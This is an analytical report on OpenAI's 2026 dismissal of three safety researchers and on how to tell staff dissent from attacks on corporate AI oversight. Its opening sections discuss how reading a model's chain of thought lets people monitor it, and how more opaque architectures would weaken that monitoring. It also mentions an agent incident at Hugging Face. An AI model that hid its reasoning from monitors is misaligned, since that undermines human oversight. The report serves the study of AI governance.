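On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, whom the press identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext and that OpenAI punished them for pressing it on safety and working closely with outsiders. Three people are much easier to dismiss than the 745 employees who turned against OpenAI's board in 2023, whose dismissal would have left the company with almost no staff.

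OpenAI has not published its evidence, but the order of events is fairly clear and helps narrow down what the two sides disagree about.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. A person or a second model can read this writing, called a chain of thought, for signs of a plan to cheat or get around a restriction. This works partly because a model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each word, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. A different design could let a model carry those results forward as internal numbers that people can't read. Such a model might solve harder problems, but it would also be harder to monitor because less of its reasoning would be written down.

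Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability to read models' reasoning. Wang and researchers from several leading developers were co-authors. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter the three published after their dismissal, describes their later work. Korbak investigated why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use, and coined the term "pacing", which the July petition adopted.

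*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of an October 23 Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of the months before the dismissals. It draws on the three researchers, OpenAI's spokeswoman and people familiar with the matter.

That summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing more opaque models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt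 a copy, from which he says he had removed the company's secrets.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry, and Korbak became METR's technical contact. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) puts the inquiry's length at six days.

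METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. He therefore dealt with OpenAI's staff both as a participant in an investigation that the company had approved and as a campaigner against a type of model that it might want to build. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

### The leak inquiry

On September 1, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he said he was worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak.

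Security investigators called in Korbak, Wang, Balesni and some other employees. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the Signal chats with him. OpenAI apparently suspected that the researchers had told Greenblatt about its model designs and that he had told The Information. Greenblatt denies giving reporters confidential information, and all three researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

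The investigators saw on the phones that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

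All three had also publicly criticised the pace of AI development. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* collects their posts from September. Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, and Wang warned of the danger of rushing towards self-improving AI. Korbak wrote on September 11 that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The leak inquiry and the criticism both came shortly before the dismissals, so the timing fits either explanation.

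### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On October 8, the researchers published their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being The Information's source and argued that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This is a reasonable argument that they had no motive to leak, but it doesn't rule out an accidental leak.

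They asked OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside assessors, avoid building models that are harder to monitor, and write clear rules for staff who work with safety organisations. They also mentioned a rumour inside the company about "a shared board-level memo", which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. Nobody has explained publicly what the memo was or who supposedly shared it.

The public reply came on October 9 from OpenAI's research leaders, not from any of the bodies the researchers had written to. Financial Express published the text in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They declined to give details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They wrote that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has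 never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed that the industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to keeping models monitorable.

In the report that KJZZ carried, OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

The alleged further breach is the most important unknown in the case. If OpenAI can prove that one of the researchers gave away a model design, the argument about Signal hardly matters for that person. But the researchers can't answer an accusation that nobody has stated. OpenAI has fairly good reasons not to publish it, since describing a leaked secret could spread it further. That risk doesn't apply to telling the researchers privately in writing, because they would already know anything they had leaked. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to do so. However,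 employers often avoid giving written reasons because these can be used against them in court, so OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that its reason is false.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman on October 29, asking what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

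In August, before the dismissals, Republican state attorneys general demanded that no one at OpenAI be punished for protected whistleblowing or for reporting the company's unlawful or harmful activities, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect scrutiny if it dismissed people who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

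The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three researchers objected that the agreements gave assessors less than the employee-like access Altman had promised in September.

### The claims about each researcher

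The table shows what each researcher says OpenAI told them and how each side has responded. OpenAI's general statement that all three broke clear policies applies to every column.

| | Korbak | Balesni | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | Repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail |
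| Researcher's answer | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing the rules | OpenAI authorised the contact; he removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it; she opened a sensitive e-mail by mistake and reported it |
| OpenAI's specific answer | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason | The same | It had no problem with the access itself |
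| What remains unknown | What he told Greenblatt on Signal, and which rules applied | How far the authorisation went, and whether the edited proposal still revealed a secret | What OpenAI objected to, if not the access |

Balesni's case depends heavily on what the authorisation covered. Permission to discuss a proposal with someone doesn't cover every fact that might come up in the conversation. A written authorisation would show what OpenAI allowed, but neither side has published one.

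The proposal could also have revealed something about OpenAI's plans even if Balesni removed every technical detail. If OpenAI's safety staff are urgently trying to stop the industry from building a certain kind of model, an outsider may reasonably guess that OpenAI is considering one. Balesni and his employer could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the edited version contained a secret.

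Korbak's defence is that nobody had run such an investigation before. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies during the work and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. If the rules were unclear, OpenAI could have clarified them and warned him. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct, so he may have broken a written rule even if he told Greenblatt nothing secret. But using Signal seems a minor reason to dismiss someone if colleagues use it for work without being punished.

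Wang's case is the most puzzling. She says that e-mails to the executive appeared in her inbox among her own, with nothing to show whom they were for. OpenAI's records could therefore correctly show that she repeatedly opened the executive's messages, even if she never meant to. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access nearly a year before she opened the sensitive e-mail, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening it. Both claims should be easy to check. OpenAI may object to something she did after reading the e-mail, but she says she did not share its contents.

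### What the disappearing messages can prove

Korbak and Balesni say one reason OpenAI's leaders gave for dismissing them was that they used disappearing messages on Signal. Signal deletes these messages from both phones, so conversations that might have proved a leak or cleared the researchers could have been gone before investigators looked.

The setting is poor evidence of leaking, because careful people use it whether or not they have anything to hide. Korbak called it "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. He had a plausible reason to use it, since without it anyone who stole his phone could have read months of messages about an unresolved security incident.

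OpenAI has a better argument about records. The Hugging Face attack was always likely to lead to a lawsuit, and TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November for allegedly failing to contain its experimental systems, which the company disputes. A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant messages, which is hard to do if its technical contact discusses the incident in disappearing chats. Using such chats would be a legitimate reason to discipline him, but it would not show that he leaked anything. OpenAI has not publicly given it as the reason.

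### Does it matter that the reasons differed?

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that OpenAI's stated reasons were probably pretexts. He points out that they were weak and differed from person to person, although OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour. He found the real motive even less clear after OpenAI referred to a larger, unspecified breach.

The leak inquiry could be a more innocent explanation for the timing. Investigators looking for one leaker could have examined several people, found a different violation by each, and reported everything together. This would explain both the simultaneous meetings and the different reasons given. It would not show that the violations were serious enough for dismissal, or that OpenAI would have acted on them if it had found the leaker. In its published statements, OpenAI does not accuse the three of being The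 Information's source.

Reports also differ somewhat on what the researchers allegedly shared. The Journal's sources describe model designs, while Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could mean its computer systems rather than its models.

### Secrets and frank conversations

A rival that learned that a certain model design works could skip many expensive failed experiments. Even one sentence confirming that OpenAI had successfully tried an approach on a large model could be very valuable. Other developers have the same worry. Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access in October but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks.

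But outside assessors can learn much more from staff who talk freely. METR had six days to understand a vast number of messages between agents, and it needed someone at OpenAI to explain what the records meant and which were missing. An employee who fears dismissal will probably answer assessors' questions, but may not mention something the assessors haven't thought to ask about.

The two interests conflict most directly over model designs. A model's design affects whether anyone can read its reasoning, so an assessor who knows nothing about the design may not know how far to trust the monitoring. Companies also can't agree to avoid a dangerous design without describing it in some way. OpenAI is entitled to limit these conversations, but if it forbids them entirely, its assessors must take its word on one of the questions they most need to examine.

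The law currently favours OpenAI on this point, because California's whistleblower protections don't cover disclosures to private groups. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, thought this was probably the right policy, but he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted acceptably.

The researchers might have a different legal argument. Korbak had told OpenAI colleagues that METR was getting too little access, and all three say they raised concerns internally about designs that would make models harder to control. If any of those concerns met the conditions in California's law, dismissing someone for raising them could be illegal, even though talking to Greenblatt was unprotected.

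### Are colleagues now afraid to speak?

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang similarly wrote that the dismissals were a warning to everyone still at OpenAI that they "could be next". These accounts are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with the company. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff or a count of safety reports before and after October 1.

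The fear would be understandable, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure they won't do the same. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that OpenAI's current staff had not commented on the dismissals, while most outsiders who did comment believed the researchers. Fear could explain the staff's silence, but they may also have known little about the dismissals or thought it wrong to discuss former colleagues in public.

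The dismissals didn't silence everyone. In November, people familiar with discussions at OpenAI were among those who told Axios about dangerous unreleased models. They spoke anonymously, whereas OpenAI staff had posted similar worries under their own names in September. Fear could explain the change, but people also tend to ask for anonymity when they describe confidential models rather than their own opinions.

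### Two earlier dismissals

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". She did not name the others, but two earlier disputes were similar in some ways.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for alleged leaking and denies that his security memo to the board was the reason. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which relays a report by The Information, OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over the same allegation, and it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

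In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about safety preparations that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything he considered sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. If his account is right, the case closely resembles Balesni's, since both men thought they had removed the secrets from a document before sharing it.

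OpenAI might have dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking, for his memo, for taking the losing side in the 2023 dispute over Altman's removal, or for some combination of these. He was an ally of Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Aschenbrenner appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

The second dispute concerns the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed the launch of AI erotica in ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

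Her alleged misconduct was unrelated to her warning, so an investigator could interview the colleague and other witnesses without deciding whether she was right about the product. Korbak and Balesni's alleged misconduct happened partly in the same conversations as their safety work, so judging whether they broke the rules means deciding how freely a safety researcher may talk to outsiders.

These cases don't establish that OpenAI dismisses its critics. Each involves a disputed accusation, and considering the cases together doesn't resolve any of the disputes. Many other critics also stayed at the company. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", and there are no reports that the company dismissed the others for signing. It is therefore unlikely that the three were dismissed just for signing a petition. This is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI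 punishes the smaller number of people who help outsiders examine its models.

### How to tell discipline from retaliation

The key question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed the three researchers for handling information the same way if they had never challenged the company on safety. If so, the dismissals were discipline, though perhaps harsh. Otherwise, they were retaliation, even if the researchers did break a rule.

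The best evidence of whether the dismissals were retaliation would probably be how OpenAI treated other employees. In a hypothetical case, a company's leak inquiry finds that eight people used disappearing messages to discuss work with outsiders. The company dismisses the three who had publicly criticised it and warns the other five. If all eight shared similar information, the dismissals would look very much like retaliation. If the three had shared model designs and the five had only arranged meetings, the dismissals would look like discipline. OpenAI's investigators questioned people besides Korbak, Wang and Balesni, so such a comparison may be possible, but the company hasn't said what it found or what happened to those people.

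It would also help to know how the investigators chose whom to question. They might have started with everyone who had access to the facts in The Information's article, or with everyone known to talk to Greenblatt. Either would be a normal way to look for a leak. Starting with the company's most outspoken safety researchers would be much more suspicious, though the investigators could still have found a real violation that way.

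Records of the decision could show who made it and when. If managers were discussing how to get rid of Korbak while he was arguing for more access for METR, the later discovery of his Signal settings would look like an excuse to dismiss him. If they supported him until the investigators reported, his claim would be weaker. In its reply, OpenAI said it had championed the three researchers' voices and supported their work. Performance reviews and messages from the summer should show whether it did.

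Korbak and Balesni would have a strong defence if they had written permission for what they did, or could show that OpenAI wrote the relevant rule afterwards. OpenAI's case would be strong if it had already warned them about the same conduct. OpenAI says they violated policies more than once, but it does not say whether anyone told them so before dismissing them.

If one of the researchers sued, a court could order OpenAI to produce much of this evidence, and under California law the company might have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI could also ask an outside law firm to examine the case and publish a summary, as it did after Altman's removal. The firm could read the surviving Signal messages, compare the three researchers with other employees and ask the three to respond to the unstated accusation, without revealing a model design to anyone else.

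## How can dissent be told from an attack on oversight?

Even if a court established why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, its finding would not settle whether anyone in the dispute had weakened the checks on the company. An employee's breach of confidentiality may not hinder safety reviewers at all, and executives can hinder those reviewers in ways that no rule forbids.

Contained dissent challenges a decision but leaves the bodies that make and check decisions able to do their work. An attack on oversight removes, bypasses or captures a checking body, or withholds information from it. Both staff and executives can attack oversight. "Attack" describes the effect on the checking body, so someone can attack oversight with good motives, and may occasionally be right to do so.

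### Five questions

The test below is this report's own way of telling dissent from an attack on oversight. It is not a legal standard, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't use it in their published policies.

1. Is the target a decision or the body that checks it?
2. Can that body still get information?
3. Can it still decide and be obeyed?
4. Was a working channel available, and did anyone try it?
5. Can anyone reverse the act?

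Outsiders can rarely establish people's motives, so what people demand or change is a better guide to whether they are targeting a decision or the body that oversees it. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee approves a launch and an engineer writes to it calling the launch reckless, she is contesting a decision. If she demands that the committee's members resign, she is targeting the committee. An executive who launches a model without showing the committee the test results is also targeting it, even if he likes all its members, because he has taken away its part in the decision.

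An oversight body can keep its formal powers and still be useless if nobody tells it what is going on. In the earlier hypothetical, the launch lead told a colleague to leave a monitoring gap out of a report, which kept the Safety Advisory Group from acting on the gap even though its membership hadn't changed. But people can only withhold what they know. Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the board's committee about earlier failures of its test environments before the Hugging Face attack. If the committee wasn't told, executives attacked oversight only if they understood those failures and kept quiet, rather than missing their significance themselves.

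Whether a body can still decide depends on which powers it had originally. OpenAI's leaders have the right to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so doing that isn't an attack on oversight. It would be an attack if they launched a model that the board's committee had ordered them to hold back. A company can also reduce a body's authority by rewriting the rules. The Preparedness Framework makes the advisory group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI left this responsibility out of its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that California can enforce.

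An escalation channel works if it reaches someone who can change the decision in time and doesn't depend on the person who made it. Someone who has a working channel has less excuse for going around it. This applies to executives too. A head of research who thinks a safety team is obstructing his launches can take the dispute to the board before he breaks up the team.

Some acts are much easier to undo than others. Organisers can withdraw a petition, and a company can restart a training run it has paused, but nobody can take back a model design once a rival has seen it. After a reorganisation, a company can recreate a team in a day, but the people who knew how to do the work may have left by then.

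An act is an attack if it targets an oversight body and leaves that body without information it needs or unable to use its powers. If the body can still do its job, but less well, it is fairer to say the act weakened it. The last two questions help show how much excuse the person had and how hard the damage will be to repair, but they don't change the classification.

Suppose two employees think a board committee is about to approve a dangerous model. One sends the committee a furious memo accusing it of negligence. The other secretly alters a test result to make the model look worse, so that the committee will delay it. Both want caution, and both may be right about the model. The memo might even leave the committee better informed, but only the second employee has attacked its oversight, by giving it false evidence.

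### Attacks from above

Executives can disable a check more easily than their staff can. Employees usually need to act in large numbers or have access to a secret. An executive can cut a budget, move a team or dismiss a reviewer as part of ordinary management, and may believe that doing so is good management.

Executives can also put pressure on an individual overseer. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman criticised Helen Toner, then one of the directors supervising him, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. A chief executive is entitled to argue with a director about a paper. But Toner has said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. If she is right, that would be an attack on oversight, even though it failed. Altman maintains that he is honest and trustworthy.

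Decisions to dissolve or reorganise safety teams are harder to classify because many of these teams do research and have no formal say over a release.

### Google's Ethical AI team

Google's Ethical AI team studied the social harms of AI. It could advise colleagues and publish papers, but it had no veto over products. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led the team with Margaret Mitchell, co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of very large language models. The paper discussed their energy use, the prejudices they pick up from online text, and how easily people mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

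Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't meet her conditions she would work out a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an e-mail criticising Google's diversity efforts and its treatment of her. In December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of the e-mail were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

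Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in a message to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues doubted that Google normally enforced such standards. Nicolas Le Roux, another researcher there, said reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for how well they covered earlier research. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

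Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been using a script to search her messages for examples of how Google had mistreated Gebru. Google kept the team but placed it under Marian Croak, who became head of a new centre for responsible AI.

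In under three months, Google removed both leaders of a group that criticised its technology. This weakened a useful source of criticism, but it didn't disable a formal check, because the team had never been one. The paper still came out in March 2021. People still dispute whether Google acted to silence the two women or to enforce its rules.

Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" and that managers had asked some authors to make their work sound more positive. Dean said that Google supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process. The extra review is less famous than the removal of two people, which mostly affects one team, but it may have mattered more for oversight because such a rule can affect what outsiders learn from all of a company's researchers.

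### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team's work on controlling future models, both resigned in May 2024. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into the company's wider research.

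Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). OpenAI told Bloomberg that integrating the group across its research would help the company meet its safety goals. In a public reply to Leike, Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do.

The team may have been short of resources long before it lost its name. About six sources told Fortune that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for chips and never came close to providing the promised 20%. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, which would be at most a tenth of what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI could say that it had four years to spend the total, so a small share in the first year didn't by itself break the promise. But that wouldn't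 explain why it refused the requests, if the sources are right.

More researchers then left. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI, only about 16 remained. He said they had not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Their departures reduced OpenAI's capacity for safety research, but the researchers were objecting to the company's direction, not attacking oversight. Executives who deny a team resources until its members leave can get much the same result as closing it, without announcing a closure.

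Dissolving the Superalignment team left the formal checks on releases in place, because the team did research on future systems and didn't decide whether current models were safe to release. But reviewers of more capable models will need the methods it was trying to invent, so losing the team could weaken their work years later.

### OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety work several times in 2026. By February it had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor, but Platformer describes its job as promoting the company's mission, so it probably wasn't much of a check on releases. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and had left by August.

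The Information reported that Altman had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising money, supply chains and data centres. He could reasonably delegate this. But if he still made the final decision on releases, delegating could put more managers between the people who find a problem and the person who decides what to do about it.

In July Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving. The company placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose job expanded to vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that OpenAI was training models much faster and had much less time between releases. He also argued that integrating safety with model development would give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web reports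 that critics disagreed, arguing that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product.

Both sides have a point, because the change could improve the safety teams' information while weakening their authority. A safety researcher who joins a project early can learn about a risky design months before launch, when it is still easy to change. But if her boss is also responsible for research results, she may find it harder to insist on a delay. OpenAI's policy doesn't give her a right to take her objection straight to the board's committee, and such a right would matter even more under this structure.

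Some evidence since then favours OpenAI. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, after Saachi Jain had taken over from Heidecke and the safety teams had begun reporting to Glaese. But that decision doesn't show how Jain would fare against an executive who wanted to go ahead.

The most serious dispute concerns the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The team was much closer to a real check than Superalignment was. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and divided its work among existing teams to streamline the company before a stock market listing. OpenAI denied this the next day, saying that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks,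 and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

The two accounts agree that separate people are responsible for separate dangers, but disagree about whether these people still form a team. Constantin argues that no single team now sees all the dangers, which could matter if a model were moderately dangerous in several ways at once. OpenAI could answer that Jain sees them all. An outsider would need to know whether her staff still assess the dangers together, and whether the Safety Advisory Group gets the same evidence as before.

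OpenAI reassigned the Preparedness team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024 without announcing it, and his successor later stepped down, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI had also lost Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and former safety leader Sandhini Agarwal, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). People leave jobs for many reasons, so these departures don't prove an attack on oversight, but they make it harder for anyone to gain the experience and standing needed to refuse a launch.

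### The test applied

The table also covers the petitions, the 2023 staff letter and the 2026 dismissals. "No verdict" means the public facts are too incomplete or disputed to classify the case.

| Case | Target | Can the check get information? | Can it decide and be obeyed? | Working channel tried? | Reversible? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions of 2018 and 2026 | Company decisions and public policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, open appeals to leaders or governments | Yes | Contained dissent |
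| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | The board | Less well; most directors who knew the evidence left | No; the board had to give way | Staff had no formal way to overrule the board and didn't wait for an inquiry | Partly; the directors did not return | Attack on oversight, with a serious grievance |
| Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–21 | A critical research team | Less well | It had no veto | Gebru objected internally; accounts of Google's response differ | Partly | Weakened a source of criticism; motive disputed |
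| Superalignment, 2024 | A research team | Less well in future | It had no veto | Requests for computing power reportedly failed | Partly; experienced staff left | Weakened research, but not a formal check on releases |
| Safety teams moved under research, 2026 | The teams' reporting line | Perhaps better | Perhaps less well | Unknown | Yes | No verdict |
| Preparedness team, 2026 | Disputed | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown | Probably | No verdict |
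| Three dismissals, 2026 | Disputed | Assessors kept some access; staff may tell them less | No known change | Disputed | Partly | No verdict |

The 2023 letter is the only clear attack in the table, and it came from staff. Attacks by executives are probably more common than the public cases suggest, because they are easier to hide. An executive can leave a page out of a report without anyone noticing, while hundreds of employees can't force out a board in secret. The table therefore doesn't show that staff are the greater threat to oversight.

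Either side could have attacked oversight in the events behind the dismissals, or neither. Leaking a model design would harm OpenAI's competitive position, but it wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from checking the company. OpenAI would have attacked oversight if it dismissed the researchers to keep outside assessors from learning too much. It says it did not, and it later signed agreements with assessors, which count in its favour. However, Hindustan Times reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from an earlier pilot.

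### Could leaders use the label against any critic?

An executive who dislikes a researcher could accuse her of attacking oversight whenever she criticises a safety committee. The accusation sounds responsible, and colleagues who can't see the evidence may believe it. Companies already use vague phrases such as "breach of trust", which could cover anything from selling secrets to embarrassing an executive.

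The best protection for dissenters is to make anyone who accuses them of attacking oversight name the body they damaged and say what it can no longer do. If a researcher calls an oversight committee cowardly but its members can still read the test results and halt a launch, she has not attacked oversight. Rudeness, publicity and a large number of signatures are not enough to justify the accusation. Executives must also answer the same questions about their own conduct, which makes the accusation riskier for them to make.

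A company can still say that it can't describe the damage without revealing a secret. thezvi notes that OpenAI alleged a further breach in the 2026 dismissals without saying whether it had told the researchers what that breach was. In such cases, someone independent has to examine the evidence privately. Until that happens, outsiders have no good reason to accept the company's label, though they can't rule out that it is correct.

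### What if the oversight body has been captured?

Suppose the chief executive fills a safety committee with friends who approve whatever he wants. Staff who try to remove them are defending the purpose of oversight, but by the test above they seem to be attacking it. Worse, the test would then protect the chief executive's control of the committee.

OpenAI's critics think this danger is real. According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker reported that Altman's allies now fill the board. Not For Private Gain adds that two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are notable OpenAI customers, which may create conflicts of interest. However, the committee has reportedly requested delays, which a fully captured committee would be unlikely to do.

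Filling an oversight committee with friends is itself an attack on oversight, so the test should be applied first to whoever did it. If the members already can't decide independently, removing them destroys little. Staff who want to remove them should have evidence that the committee is captured, such as members who depend on the executives they check, or serious warnings that the committee refused to hear. An approval the staff disagree with isn't enough. Their sincerity is a poor guide, because OpenAI's employees in 2023 also believed they were defending the mission against directors who had failed it.

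Dissenters should also try to repair a captured oversight body before they disable it. At OpenAI, they could ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to enforce the restructuring agreements, or press for independent directors and dedicated staff while the committee keeps its powers. If all such options have failed and a catastrophe is imminent, disabling the body could be justified. The test can't determine when that point has come, but it can at least require people to say who will do the checking once the body is disabled.

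### When a leak helps one check and harms another

A leak can help the public check a company while making it harder for the company's own reviewers to do so. The Information's report about Astra alerted outsiders to a possible loss of monitoring, but Korbak and colleagues say it set back their work on the problem. If both are true, the leaker can't be described simply as having helped or attacked oversight.

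The test works better when applied to each check separately. Suppose an engineer gives a newspaper the minutes of a safety committee, which show that it approved a launch despite a serious gap in monitoring. Regulators and the public learn something important, but the committee's members may stop writing down their doubts, and staff may stop confiding in them. In that case the leak has helped regulators and weakened the committee, and neither effect cancels the other.

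The comparison then depends on whether she could have helped the regulators while doing less harm. If she could have sent the same pages to the California Attorney General in time, the newspaper was a bad choice. If the Attorney General had already ignored them and the launch was the next morning, her choice is much easier to defend. She could also have described the monitoring gap without revealing who said what in the meeting, which would have protected the committee's frank discussions.

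Companies should have to make the same comparison when they keep something secret. Redacting an assessor's findings may protect a model design and make a developer more willing to give the assessor access, but it also makes it harder for the public to check the developer and the assessor. A developer could reduce this problem by letting a regulator read the full version.

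## Do escalation channels preserve an institution or only defuse pressure?

A company's escalation channels can look healthy from outside even if no employee's objection ever changes a decision. The company might keep its oversight bodies intact, answer every concern its staff raise and punish nobody for raising one.

There are two main hypotheses about what escalation channels do. On the correction hypothesis, a channel brings errors to someone who can fix them while they are still easy to fix. It also keeps experts in the company, since people who sometimes win an argument have less reason to resign. On the pressure-relief hypothesis, a channel reduces the pressure on executives without changing their decisions. An employee who files a concern feels she has done her duty, and the executives who read it feel they were fair to her. Such a channel could be worse than none, because without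 it she might have organised a petition or gone to a regulator.

AI developers publish almost nothing about what happens to the concerns they receive, so the best evidence comes from older escalation channels in government and from companies in other industries.

### How Washington domesticated its doubters

The classic account of pressure relief is Thomson's *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Thomson asked how able and decent officials had produced such a disastrous policy, and what had happened to the doubters among them. He had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966, and was one of the doubters.

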